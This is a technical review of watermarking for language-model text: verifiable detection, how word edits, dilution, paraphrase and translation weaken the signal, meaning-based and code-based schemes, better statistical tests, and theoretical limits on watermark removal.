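*VOW* works with shorter text by leaving the key with the provider and making the provider's answers checkable. The provider first publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one exact test. An organisation that wants to check a confidential document mathematically disguises each combination of window and token before sending it to the provider. The provider applies the key without being able to read the text, and returns the disguised results with a proof that it used the promised key. The organisation removes the disguise, counts the green tokens and computes the p-value itself.

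The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't make a false answer pass the check. The organisation can also keep the record so that a court or another reviewer can verify the result without the provider's help. The test detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens with a threshold of 10⁻⁵. At that threshold, at most 0.32% of keys can have a false-positive rate above 0.32% on any one kind of text, by the argument behind the repaired threshold.

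A valid proof does not guarantee that a model wrote the text. The provider might have used the key elsewhere, or someone might have assembled the text with the detector's help. *VOW* demonstrates this kind of attack, which produced positive results from all three green-list detectors tested. The attacker never learned the key and needed only exact answers from the detector. A company that makes its detector more open therefore also has to limit how people can query it.

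## How editing and paraphrase weaken the signal

Most of the detection rates so far are for text exactly as the model wrote it. People often change a chatbot's text before they use it, and nearly every change removes some of the evidence.

### What one changed word does

The detector scores each token using the token itself and the seeding window in front of it. Suppose a model writes "The weather today was cold and grey", each word is one token, and the window is four tokens long. If an editor changes "cold" to "wet", the score of "wet" is as random as in human text, because the watermark played no part in choosing it. The scores of "and", "grey" and the next two tokens become equally random, because "cold" was in their windows and the detector now computes different keyed numbers from the ones the model used. The token after those keeps its original window and score.

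An inserted word also does only local damage. It gets a random score and disturbs the windows of the next four tokens. Later tokens move one place along, but their scores stay the same because the detector reads each window from the passage itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use a fixed list of random numbers. One insertion puts every later token out of step with that list, so their detector has to search for insertions and deletions.

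Now suppose someone replaces a share r of the tokens, chosen independently at random, and the window holds h tokens. A score survives only if the token and its whole window survive, so the surviving share is about

(1 − r)^(h + 1).

The lost scores average what chance would give, and the standard deviation hardly changes, so the expected z-score falls in the same proportion. The table shows the share of scores that survive and, in brackets, what remains of a z-score of 8:

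| Tokens replaced | Fixed list, no window | One-token window | Four-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% (7.2) | 81% (6.5) | 59% (4.7) |
| 25% | 75% (6.0) | 56% (4.5) | 24% (1.9) |
| 50% | 50% (4.0) | 25% (2.0) | 3% (0.25) |

The fixed list that Zhao and colleagues proposed withstands about twice as many edits as KGW with a one-token window because each edit affects one score instead of two. *Watermarking AI Text with Markov Chains*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a scheme that sorts tokens into groups and allows only some groups at each step. It calculates the expected score from the share of tokens replaced. As that share grows, the score should approach the one that unwatermarked text gets by chance.

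A long window does less harm if only one of its tokens determines the keyed numbers. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested such a window with four tokens. In a simple version of the rule, a keyed function gives each token in the window a number, and the token with the smallest number becomes the seed. An edit then affects a later token only if it removes the seed or brings in a token with a smaller number. With 25% of tokens replaced, about 48% of the scores survive, compared with 24% when all four tokens determine the seed. The drawback is that a common word with a small number will often be the seed, so the same green lists recur, much as they do with a short window.

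### Which words people change

The formula assumes that the edits are scattered. If someone rewrites 50 consecutive tokens of a 200-token passage, a detector with a four-token window loses 54 of the 200 scores and keeps the other 73%. If the 50 changes are spread at random, it keeps only 24%. The damage therefore depends on where the changes are as well as on how many there are.

People also tend to replace words that have synonyms, and rarely a name like "Mathematica". Words with synonyms are mostly where the model had a choice too, and so where the evidence of the watermark is. Even with a fixed list, replacing a quarter of the tokens therefore probably removes more than a quarter of the signal.

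Ordinary copy-editing can weaken the signal for the same reason. With a four-token window, changing 5% of the tokens leaves 77% of the scores unchanged and lowers a z-score of 5 to 3.9. A newspaper that wants to check a manuscript should test it before anyone edits it.

OpenAI measured how editing affects textGrain, using passages of 400 tokens. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. According to Rijo, OpenAI's target false-positive rate was 1%.

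The detection rate fell faster than the signal because many passages were not far above the threshold before editing. A false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a z-score of 2.33. If all the passages had the same expected z-score, the three detection rates would imply averages of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Under that assumption, 73% of the signal remained after the lighter editing and 37% after the heavier.

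That is somewhat better than the 59% and 24% in the table for a four-token window, the length Dao and colleagues used in their reimplementation of textGrain. Long words may explain part of the difference, because changing a three-token word replaces three adjacent tokens, which disturbs fewer windows than three scattered changes. But real passages differ in how predictable they are, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

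After the heavier editing, the detector is still 17 times as likely to flag a watermarked passage as a human one, so a positive result remains useful evidence. A negative result provides almost no evidence of who wrote the passage, because the detector would not flag 83% of the edited watermarked passages or 99% of the human ones.

### Adding other text

Mixing watermarked text with human writing leaves most of the watermarked scores intact. Only the first few tokens after each join have altered windows. But the human tokens dilute the signal, as in the earlier example of a 100-token passage in a 1,000-token document. In general, if a passage of n tokens has a z-score of z, the expected z-score of a document of N tokens that contains it is

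z × √(n/N).

A passage with a z-score of 8 gives 4 in a document four times as long as itself.

Shortening a passage also weakens the signal. The remaining tokens keep their scores, but there are fewer of them. If a passage has a z-score of 8, half of it has an average z-score of about 5.7.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested dilution by inserting watermarked text from LLaMA-7B into human documents. They used a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and reported most results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

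Their paper gives inconsistent AUCs for 600-token documents in which a quarter of the tokens were watermarked. The AUC is above 0.95 in the list of contributions but below 0.85 in the results section. The higher figure fits the dilution formula better. For unedited texts of about 200 tokens, the AUC was above 0.999, which implies an average z-score of at least 4.4 if the scores are roughly normal. At 600 tokens, the average would be at least 7.6. With only a quarter of the tokens watermarked, it would fall to a quarter of that, or at least 1.9, which gives an AUC of about 0.91 or more.

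When only a tenth of the document was watermarked, a detector that searched for the continuous span with the strongest signal did much better than one that scored the whole document. Such a search needs a stricter threshold, as does testing each paragraph separately.

### Why paraphrase does more damage

A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes most of the tokens and their order. For example, "The weather today was cold and grey" might become "It was a chilly, overcast day". Only "was" remains, and it follows a different word, so its colour may change if the list depends on the previous word. With a fixed list, "was" would keep its colour, but it is weak evidence because a model would write it in most sentences about past weather, with or without a watermark.

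Watermarking and paraphrasing are both possible because most things can be said in many valid ways. When only one output is valid, it can't carry a watermark or be paraphrased. People and models that paraphrase tend to keep names, numbers, quotations and technical terms. The original model had little choice about most of these, so they probably contain less evidence of the watermark per token than the words the paraphrase replaced.

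Translation replaces nearly every token. A few names and figures may survive, but their windows usually don't. If 2% of the scores survived, a z-score of 8 would fall to 0.16, and no text of ordinary length would make up for that. Rijo writes that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates a passage, but he gives no rate for either. He also quotes OpenAI's reason for treating text differently from images and audio, which was "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited."

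If a watermarked model rewrites a text, the new version may carry that model's watermark. 樊 notes that the companies' schemes are incompatible and that each detector recognises only its own company's output. If Claude paraphrases a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI's detector may find nothing while Anthropic's finds a watermark. An editor with access to only one detector could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

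### Paraphrasing models and human writers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used two paraphrasers. One was GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT, with a prompt they had tuned for paraphrase quality. The other was DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023.

For texts of about 200 tokens, paraphrasing lowered the AUC from almost 1 by 0.05 to 0.15. For texts of 600 tokens, it lowered the AUC by less than 0.1. Paraphrasing also shortened the longer texts, to about 500 tokens with DIPPER and 300 with GPT-3.5, which often summarised instead of paraphrasing. Halving a text's length would by itself reduce the z-score by 29%, so some of the loss attributed to GPT-3.5 came from having less text to test.

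The researchers also recruited 14 graduate students with writing experience. The students reworded answers from Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, and knew that the aim was to remove the watermark. They had to keep the meaning and roughly the length, and the best could win one of three $100 gift certificates. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but the detector could still find it on average after about 800 tokens, or 600 English words, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

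That last result is impressive given the strict threshold, but it shows how little of the signal was left. The threshold corresponds to a z-score of about 4.26, which an 800-token text reaches with about 252 green tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance. So the reworded texts were about 31.5% green instead of 25%.

Detection was much worse in a newer test with DIPPER. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) applied five watermarks to Llama-3-8B: KGW, Unigram, Gumbel, SynthID-Text and k-SemStamp, a variant of SemStamp. The model answered questions, summarised news and wrote essays. Averaged over the three tasks, DIPPER reduced the AUC substantially for every watermark, by up to 49.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages were between 95.5 and 99.7 before paraphrasing, so the scheme that lost the most fell to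 between about 46 and 51, which is no better than guessing.

Saito and colleagues compared these watermarks with their own alternative, which trains a model to write text that a particular classifier recognises. Their method lost only 1.2 points after the paraphrase. They ran all the watermarks at the default settings of a public toolkit, and a better-tuned watermark might have lost less. Still, poor tuning can't easily explain a fall to chance level, since the schemes worked well before the paraphrase.

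### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that the green list in the 2024 study was more robust than textGrain, because its AUC stayed above 0.85 after a full paraphrase while textGrain's detection rate fell to 17% after an edit to a quarter of the words. But these are different measures. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts are normal with the same spread, an AUC converts to a detection rate as follows:

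| AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Detection rate at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 54% |

An AUC of 0.85 is thus roughly equivalent to a detection rate of 17% to 19% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two results are about the same, although one is for 200 tokens after a full paraphrase and the other is for 400 tokens with scattered words replaced by synonyms.

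Even this conversion can mislead. Saito and colleagues published both AUC and detection rate for unedited answers to the same set of questions. For KGW, the AUC of 99.6 points predicts a detection rate of 92%, and they measured 90%. For Gumbel, the AUC predicts 79%, and they measured 76%. But for SynthID-Text, the AUC of 93.5 points predicts 43%, and the detector found only 17.3% of the answers. Unigram had a slightly lower AUC, 93.1, but more than twice the detection rate, 37.7%.

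SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 17% on unedited answers in one experiment, and textGrain had the same rate on heavily edited passages in another. Neither number helps much in choosing between the two.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark for owners whose model has been stolen. It is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The owner trains three secret experts to favour a fixed green list. To test a passage, the owner runs it through a copy of the marked model to see where those experts are active, then counts green tokens only at the positions that follow. On unedited 300-token passages, this test detected the watermark an average of 92.5% of the time across eight models, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

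The main robustness figures from te Lintelo and colleagues are for changes to the model. The detection rate was still 60% to 66% after a thief had trained the stolen model for another 1,000 steps, and 79% to 81% for text from a second model trained on its output. The text was not edited in either case, so these rates can't be compared with those for edited text.

The green list in this scheme never changes, so there is no seeding window for an edit to break. But a model's choice of experts at each position depends on all the text before it, so one early edit could change which positions the owner counts much later in the passage. The detector would then miss some marked tokens and include some unmarked ones, diluting the signal.

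In *Mark My Words* (2023), Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues argued that watermarks needed a systematic common evaluation and proposed a benchmark. A fair comparison of watermarking schemes on edited text would need at least the same model, prompts, text length, paraphraser and false-positive rate, and the schemes would have to match in text quality before editing.

### Whether longer texts solve the problem

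Most of these numbers are discouraging, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that a paraphrase almost always keeps some fragments of the original, such as a phrase or a long word made of several tokens. If these fragments leave even a slight excess of green tokens, a detector will find it in a long enough text. In their view, paraphrasing only raises the amount of text a detector needs, and an attack should be judged by that amount.

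Suppose each token is more likely to be green than chance by a factor of 1 + ε. The expected z-score reaches z after

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a z-score of 4, this is 48/ε²:

| Green tokens in the text | ε | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 48 |
| 37.5% | 0.5 | 192 |
| 31.5% | 0.26 | about 710 |
| 27.5% | 0.1 | 4,800 |
| 26% | 0.04 | 30,000 |

The mathematics is right, and the experiments, though limited, support it. After paraphrasing, the AUC rose with text length and exceeded 0.9 by 600 tokens. The argument is strong for a website that can pool hundreds of posts from one account.

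Detection of rewritten text is much weaker for a single document, whose length is fixed. A 500-word essay has about 670 tokens, fewer than the 800 at which the human rewrites crossed the detection threshold on average. Even at 800 tokens, about half of such rewrites would presumably still be below the threshold.

The window in the main experiments was also only one token long. If a rewrite replaces 45% of the tokens at random, 30% of the scores survive with a one-token window, but only 5% with a four-token window. The four-token scheme would then need about 36 times as much text to reach the same z-score. Real rewrites keep whole phrases, so the gap should be smaller in practice, and seeding from a single token in the window narrows it further. But Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with a four-token window, so the 800-token figure may not apply to it.

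Longer text can't always make up for a weakened signal. The formula assumes that human writing is exactly 25% green, but this was not true under the bad keys in Dao and colleagues' tests. If human text is 26% green under the provider's key, the detector can't distinguish it from a paraphrase that is also 26% green, however long the texts are. With enough text, both would look watermarked. The detector can recover a faint signal only when the signal is clearly larger than the key's own bias.

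GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models can probably reword a text more thoroughly, though none of these studies measured this. I take the 2024 results as evidence that casual rewording often leaves a trace of the watermark in long texts, but I wouldn't assume they hold for a determined rewriter in 2026.

Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, seems to take a similar view. He told 樊 that the watermark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and that it works poorly on carefully rewritten text. The metadata label that Chinese rules require for AI-generated content, by contrast, can survive any amount of rewording inside the file but is easily lost when someone copies the words into another document.

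## Schemes and detectors built to survive rewording

A semantic watermark is tied to the meaning of a passage, so it is more likely to survive a paraphrase than one tied to the exact tokens. Some researchers instead use error-correcting codes, which keep a signal readable when part of it is lost. Others improve the detection test without changing the watermark.

### Choosing sentences by their meaning

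Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, proposed marking whole sentences, an idea that SeqMark later adapted for translations. Their program writes each sentence in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns the previous sentence into a vector of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Three secret planes divide the vector space into eight regions, and the program finds the region that contains the vector.
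3. That region determines which two of the eight regions are green for the next sentence.
4. The model writes candidates for the next sentence until one falls in a green region or the attempts run out.

The detector repeats the first three steps and counts how many sentences fall in green regions. About a quarter would fall there by chance. If all ten sentences of a passage are in green regions, the p-value is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

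A good paraphrase should have nearly the same vector as the original, but its vector can still fall in another region if the original's was close to a plane. Hou and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give a sentence and its paraphrase similar vectors, and they reject any candidate whose vector is too close to a plane. With this margin, the model writes an average of 13.8 sentences for each one it keeps. Generation takes 20.9 times as long as it does without a watermark, compared with 5.3 times as long when the watermark is used without the margin.

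The table shows detection rates for 200-token news texts from OPT-1.3B at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pegasus and Parrot are small paraphrasing models.

| Paraphraser | Green list (KGW) | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, least similar wording | 5.9% | 31.3% |

For the last row, GPT-3.5 wrote ten versions of each sentence. The researchers kept the one that shared the fewest pairs of adjacent words with the original, as long as its meaning was close enough.

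SemStamp does much better than the green list against the stronger paraphrasers, but it still misses about two thirds of the news texts that GPT-3.5 reworded. It hardly affects text quality as measured by perplexity, the usual measure, which rose from 10.02 to 10.20 with SemStamp and to 12.17 with the green list.

All these paraphrasers worked on one sentence at a time, which suits SemStamp. DIPPER can also reorder sentences, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that SemStamp does not withstand reordering. Each sentence's green regions depend on the sentence before it, so changing one sentence can spoil both its own score and the next sentence's. Suppose a paraphrase leaves 70% of the sentences in their original regions. Only about 49% of sentences then keep both their own region and that of the previous sentence. If a quarter of the others are green by chance, a ten-sentence passage has about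 six green sentences, which gives a p-value of 0.02 and would not pass a 1% threshold. *SAMark* (2026) notes that sentence-level schemes inherited this dependence on earlier text from KGW.

The same dependence can cause false positives. The previous sentence can be in only eight regions, so each key has at most eight sets of green regions. If a human report stays on one subject and most of its sentences fall in one region, about one key in four will make that region green when the previous sentence is also in it, and the report will look watermarked. Hou and colleagues set their threshold using human texts instead of a formula, but as with other calibrated detectors, this works only for texts like those in the sample.

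*k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the random planes with clusters of sentences with similar meanings, so a boundary is less likely to separate a sentence from its paraphrase. It finds the clusters in one kind of text, so a provider might need different clusters for news and fiction. According to *DenMark*, the model still has to generate about 13 candidates for each sentence it keeps.

### Green lists that depend on meaning

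Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, keep the green list but base it on the meaning of the preceding text. In their scheme, SIR, an encoder turns all the preceding text into a vector, and a small network turns that vector into a score close to 1 or −1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program adds δ times the score to the token's logit, so tokens with a score near 1 are in effect green. The researchers trained the network to give similar scores after texts with similar meanings, and to favour no token on average.

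Suppose someone changes "The weather today was cold and grey" to "The weather today was chilly and grey". With SIR, "grey" will probably keep its colour because the meaning of the preceding text has hardly changed. "Chilly" may have a different colour from "cold", since its score could be either 1 or −1. Liu and colleagues found SIR about as robust as a single fixed green list, which they consider close to the limit for watermarks that change logits. Unlike a fixed list, SIR varies the favoured words with the subject, so outsiders can't learn them just by counting which words are unusually common.

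SIR adds little time to generation because the encoder can run alongside the model. Its weakness is error control. The detector averages a passage's token scores and checks whether the result is well above zero. On human text the network's scores average only approximately zero, and Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee this for kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The list also changes slowly as the text grows, so a word that occurs many times may have the same colour each time, which makes the scores less independent, as with Unigram.

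*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) also gives similar scores to tokens with similar meanings. "Chilly" would then probably have the same colour as "cold", and replacing one with the other would do little to weaken the watermark. But if "overcast" and "grey" also have the same colour, the choice between them no longer provides evidence of a watermark. The watermark has to rely on places where the model can choose between different meanings, which are presumably rarer than places where it can choose between different wordings.

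### OpenStamp and DenMark

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, use a similar idea for models that anyone can download. Users run these models with their own sampling program, so they could delete the watermarking step. *OpenStamp* instead changes the weights of the model's last layer, which computes the logits. The changed layer sorts contexts by meaning and favours similar green lists for contexts with similar meanings.

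To test a passage, the developer computes the probability of each token with both the marked and the original model, and averages

log(probability with the marked model / probability with the original model).

Bakshi and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 200-token texts and measured detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
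| OpenStamp | 90.7% | 79.1% |
| OpenStamp without the step that aligns similar meanings | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| SIR | 75.3% | 76.3% |

On Llama, OpenStamp is clearly better than SIR. On Mistral, its lead of 2.8 percentage points is smaller than SIR's variation between runs. The watermark did not significantly change Llama's accuracy on three benchmarks.

The developer must keep the original weights private, so the method can't mark a model that is already public. Detection also requires running the model, and the score has no valid p-value. Unmarked text usually scores differently depending on who or what wrote it, so a threshold that flags 1% of human news articles could flag a different share of other models' output.

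DenMark watermarks text from diffusion language models. SemStamp's method doesn't suit these models because they have no complete sentence to accept or reject while they are still filling in tokens. DenMark divides the answer into stretches of a fixed number of tokens and compares several candidates before committing to new tokens in a stretch. For each candidate, it temporarily fills the remaining gaps a few times and converts the results into vectors. It keeps the candidate whose vectors align best with directions set by the key.

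The researchers tested DenMark on four models and three sets of prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite, shorten, expand or paraphrase the answers. The average detection rate was 80.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 44.0% for the best competing scheme. Rewording shifts the boundaries between stretches, so the detector tries several stretch lengths. It calibrates the p-value on unwatermarked texts of similar length and corrects it for the number of attempts.

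DenMark's main drawback is that it slows generation from 0.054 seconds per token to 0.642. At that speed, a 400-token answer takes more than four minutes instead of 22 seconds.

### Treating edits as noise

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to data sent over an unreliable connection, so that the receiver can reconstruct the message when some symbols arrive wrong. A watermark can use one if the model's choices represent a codeword and edits count as transmission errors.

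In 2024 Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. The program draws a new codeword for each answer and uses it in place of the sampler's random numbers. Each token then tends to agree with one part of the codeword. Because the codeword is new each time, the same prompt can still give different answers.

The detector can recognise a codeword by secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions, chosen so that every codeword has an even number of 1s there. In unrelated text, a check holds half the time. If each bit is wrong with probability e, a check on three positions holds with probability

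(1 + (1 − 2e)³) / 2.

With 10% of the bits wrong, a parity check on three positions passes with probability 0.756, and about 60 independent checks give an average z-score of 4. With 40% wrong, the probability is 0.504, and the detector needs about 250,000 checks to reach the same average. Secure codes use checks on more positions, so errors weaken detection even more. Some errors occur before anyone edits the text. When the model can write only "Mathematica", for example, the token matches its part of the codeword only by chance.

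Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers random substitutions and deletions that affect a limited share of the text. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra extended the approach to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Their detector tolerates edits up to a fixed fraction of the text's length, even if an attacker chooses where to make them.

### Looking for surviving pieces of a code

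Deletions are difficult for many codes because every later symbol moves to the wrong position. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RMCW*, avoid having to recover the whole codeword. Their program works as follows:

1. The key sorts the vocabulary into 17 groups, numbered 0 to 16.
2. The program draws a secret polynomial in two variables, with degree at most 3. It computes the polynomial's value at each point of a 17 × 17 grid and keeps the remainder after division by 17.
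3. It reads the grid row by row. The resulting 289 numbers are the target groups for successive tokens.
4. At each position, it adds δ = 5 to the logits of all tokens in the target group.

Such a grid is a codeword of a Reed–Muller code. Along any straight line in it, the numbers follow a polynomial in one variable, again with degree at most 3. Four numbers determine this polynomial, so any others on the line are redundant. The detector takes 12 evenly spaced tokens from the passage, looks up their groups and checks whether one such polynomial fits at least 10 of them. The test works wherever in the grid the tokens came from, and the detector repeats it for many starting points and spacings.

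If each token independently has the wrong group with the probability shown, 12 tokens from one line of the grid pass this often:

| Tokens with the wrong group | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 0.00045% |
| Unrelated random groups | 0.00024% |

The paper's main theorem covers only this case, in which each token may be replaced independently. For deletions, Wang and colleagues offer an argument and experiments. Removing a whole paragraph doesn't change the spacing of tokens within the text before it or within the text after it, so many sets of 12 tokens still fit. Scattered deletions do more harm. When 10% of tokens are deleted at random, a run of 12 adjacent tokens remains intact only about 30% of the time.

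The experiments used 500-token texts from Llama-3.1-8B and a false-positive rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues also tested a watermark built on Christ and Gunn's codes:

| Change to the text | RMCW | Pseudorandom code | Green list (KGW) | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Scattered deletions | 90.0% | 55.2% | 98.2% | 79.1% |
| Deletion of continuous stretches | 98.1% | 45.9% | 96.4% | 93.8% |
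| Synonyms | 86.6% | 29.9% | 69.5% | 21.1% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 8.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

RMCW does best when someone replaces words with synonyms, partly because its groups never change and it has no seeding window for the edits to disrupt. The simpler green list does better against scattered deletions.

RMCW's bias is strong enough that adding 5 to the logits of a target group with one seventeenth of the probability raises its share to 90%. The scheme also needs fairly long text; its detection rate fell to 55.5% at 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues say the detector's p-value is only approximate and may need new calibration for other kinds of text. Repetition seems a particular risk because twelve identical tokens all have the same group number, which a constant polynomial fits perfectly. A long run of line breaks would therefore be detected as watermarked with every key unless the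 detector removed it first.

None of the four schemes withstood DIPPER. The codes' guarantees hold only up to a certain number of edits, and a paraphrase can exceed any such limit while keeping the meaning. The earlier paraphrase of the weather sentence kept only "was", so nearly every token would count as an edit. Any two English passages of similar length share some common words in the same order, so a guarantee broad enough to cover that paraphrase would probably also cover a lot of unrelated writing, and the detector would then flag human text.

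### Testing the distribution of scores

A better detector can work on text that a company has already watermarked. Most detectors add up the token scores, so if editing has left only a few strong scores, the noise from the other tokens can hide them.

A goodness-of-fit test instead checks whether the scores as a group look as they should without a watermark. For the Gumbel watermark, a token with keyed number u has a p-value of 1 − u. In unmarked text, about 1% of tokens have a p-value below 0.01, about 10% have one below 0.1, and so on. If F(r) is the actual share of the n tokens with a p-value of at most r, the z-score at that cutoff is

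z(r) = (F(r) − r) / √(r(1 − r)/n).

One version of the test in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) takes the highest z(r) over all cutoffs, leaving out the very smallest p-values because they would make the result unstable. Its threshold comes from simulations with random numbers and so accounts for the many cutoffs tried.

Suppose an edited passage has 400 tokens, and 14 of them have a p-value below 0.01, where chance would give about 4. The z-score at this cutoff is 5, and the exact binomial p-value is about one in 15,000. In Aaronson's sum, the ten extra high scores add about 47 to a total with a standard deviation of 20. If the other tokens look like human text, the sum's z-score is only 2.3, with a p-value of about one in 80. Searching over many cutoffs removes part of the count's advantage over the sum.

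Li and colleagues proved that their test reaches the Gumbel watermark's detection boundary without knowing how heavily someone edited the text. Ordinary sums of the token scores fall short of that boundary. No test of these scores can work, however long the text, if the number of tokens that keep the watermark grows more slowly than the square root of the text's length.

The gains are largest at low temperatures, where the model's output varies little. On 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.1, tests that use sums missed about 60% of watermarked texts, while the best version of the new test missed about 30%. The difference was small when the researchers replaced tokens in generated poems until the watermark became undetectable. In poems the model had memorized, the new test tolerated replacement of 39.5% of the tokens on average, compared with 38.0% for Aaronson's sum.

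He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, compared eight such tests on three watermarks. Most of the tests compare the whole shape of the distribution, so they don't depend on a few extreme scores. The table shows two of them next to the best sum, with average detection rates over three models at a target false-positive rate of 1%:

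| Text | Watermark | Best sum | Chi-squared test | Anderson–Darling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, temperature 0.3 | Gumbel | 84.9% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Unedited, temperature 0.3 | SynthID-Text | 55.6% | 89.6% | 75.5% |
| 20% of words deleted, temperature 1 | Gumbel | 99.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| 20% of words deleted, temperature 1 | SynthID-Text | 94.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |

The unedited texts had 400 tokens and the edited ones 250. The tests do much better at the low temperature, except after word deletion.

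Part of the gain at the low temperature comes from repetition. When a model repeats a phrase, the same scores occur again, and the tests respond to the unusual cluster. After He and colleagues removed repeated scores, the tests did only about as well as the sums. The false-positive rates in their test on 1,000 human texts were between 0.4% and 1.5%, but a detector that counts repeats could have a higher rate on lists, legal forms or code, where human writing can also be repetitive.

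Goodness-of-fit tests have a clearer advantage if someone who knows the key removes the strongest evidence. When the researchers replaced the highest half of the SynthID-Text scores with random ones, the best sum-based detector caught 5.5% of texts and the chi-squared test caught 99.1%. The remaining scores were unusually low, which the chi-squared test can also detect. Goodness-of-fit tests have no advantage for green lists, because each token is either green or red and the count of green tokens already contains all the information.

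These gains provide little evidence about full paraphrase. In one experiment, Li and colleagues use "paraphrase edits" to mean replacing 5% of tokens with synonyms, a much milder change than DIPPER makes.

### Whether any watermark is impossible to remove

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker who meets two conditions:

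- The attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that keep the answer good often enough, and that would lead from one good answer to the others in a reasonable number of steps.

Such an attacker can remove the watermark with little loss of quality, without knowing the key or the scheme, so the theorem also applies to semantic watermarks and codes.

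Christ, Gunn and colleagues mention this result in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* and prove that a watermark can be hard for a weaker attacker to remove. Their watermark changes the model's last layer to add a small random number to each token's logit. The attacker has the marked model and tries to make an unmarked one from it.

The proof assumes that the attacker is uncertain what high-quality text looks like, and specifically that their best guess about the original last layer is a normal distribution centred on the marked version. For a vocabulary of n tokens and random numbers with standard deviation ε, adding the watermark moves the layer by about ε√n. Removing it requires moving the layer by about εn/√(log n), because the attacker doesn't know the direction back, and in so many dimensions moving in almost any other direction barely helps. For a vocabulary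 of 50,000 tokens, the second distance is roughly 60 times the first, ignoring constants, and a change that large ruins the model.

In the experiments, the strongest attack had to lower the quality score to 0 out of 100 to bring the detection rate down to 50%, while unmarked text scored about 60. The proof for text also requires enough entropy and covers only attackers who change the biases in the model's last layer.

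Both theorems can be true because they concern attackers with different knowledge. Which one applies depends on whether the attacker can recognise and produce good text without relying on the marked model. Christ and colleagues accept that their assumption is necessary, since an attacker who knew enough could train an unmarked model from scratch.

For ordinary prose, the stronger attacker seems more realistic. Someone who wants to reword an essay can use another model and read the result, which takes less skill than writing the essay. Christ and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because the attacker changes the text and not the model. When Bakshi and colleagues paraphrased text with this watermark, the detection rate was 72.4% for Llama and 71.5% for Mistral. The weaker attacker is more plausible when the marked model writes so much better than any other model the attacker can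 use that rewording would make the text noticeably worse.

### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues, who introduced DIPPER, proposed a detection method that needs no watermark. The provider stores every answer its model gives. To check a passage, it searches the stored answers for one with a similar meaning and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A paraphrase can match because the search doesn't require the same words.

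Searching a provider's stored answers has the same problem as matching by meaning, because nobody can derive the rate of accidental matches. The rate also grows with the collection. If a human text had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular stored answer, a collection of a billion independent answers would give it a 63% chance of at least one match. Accidental matches would be especially likely for answers to common questions, because many people and models write much the same thing. The provider would also have to keep its users' conversations, and the search would find only text from its own service.
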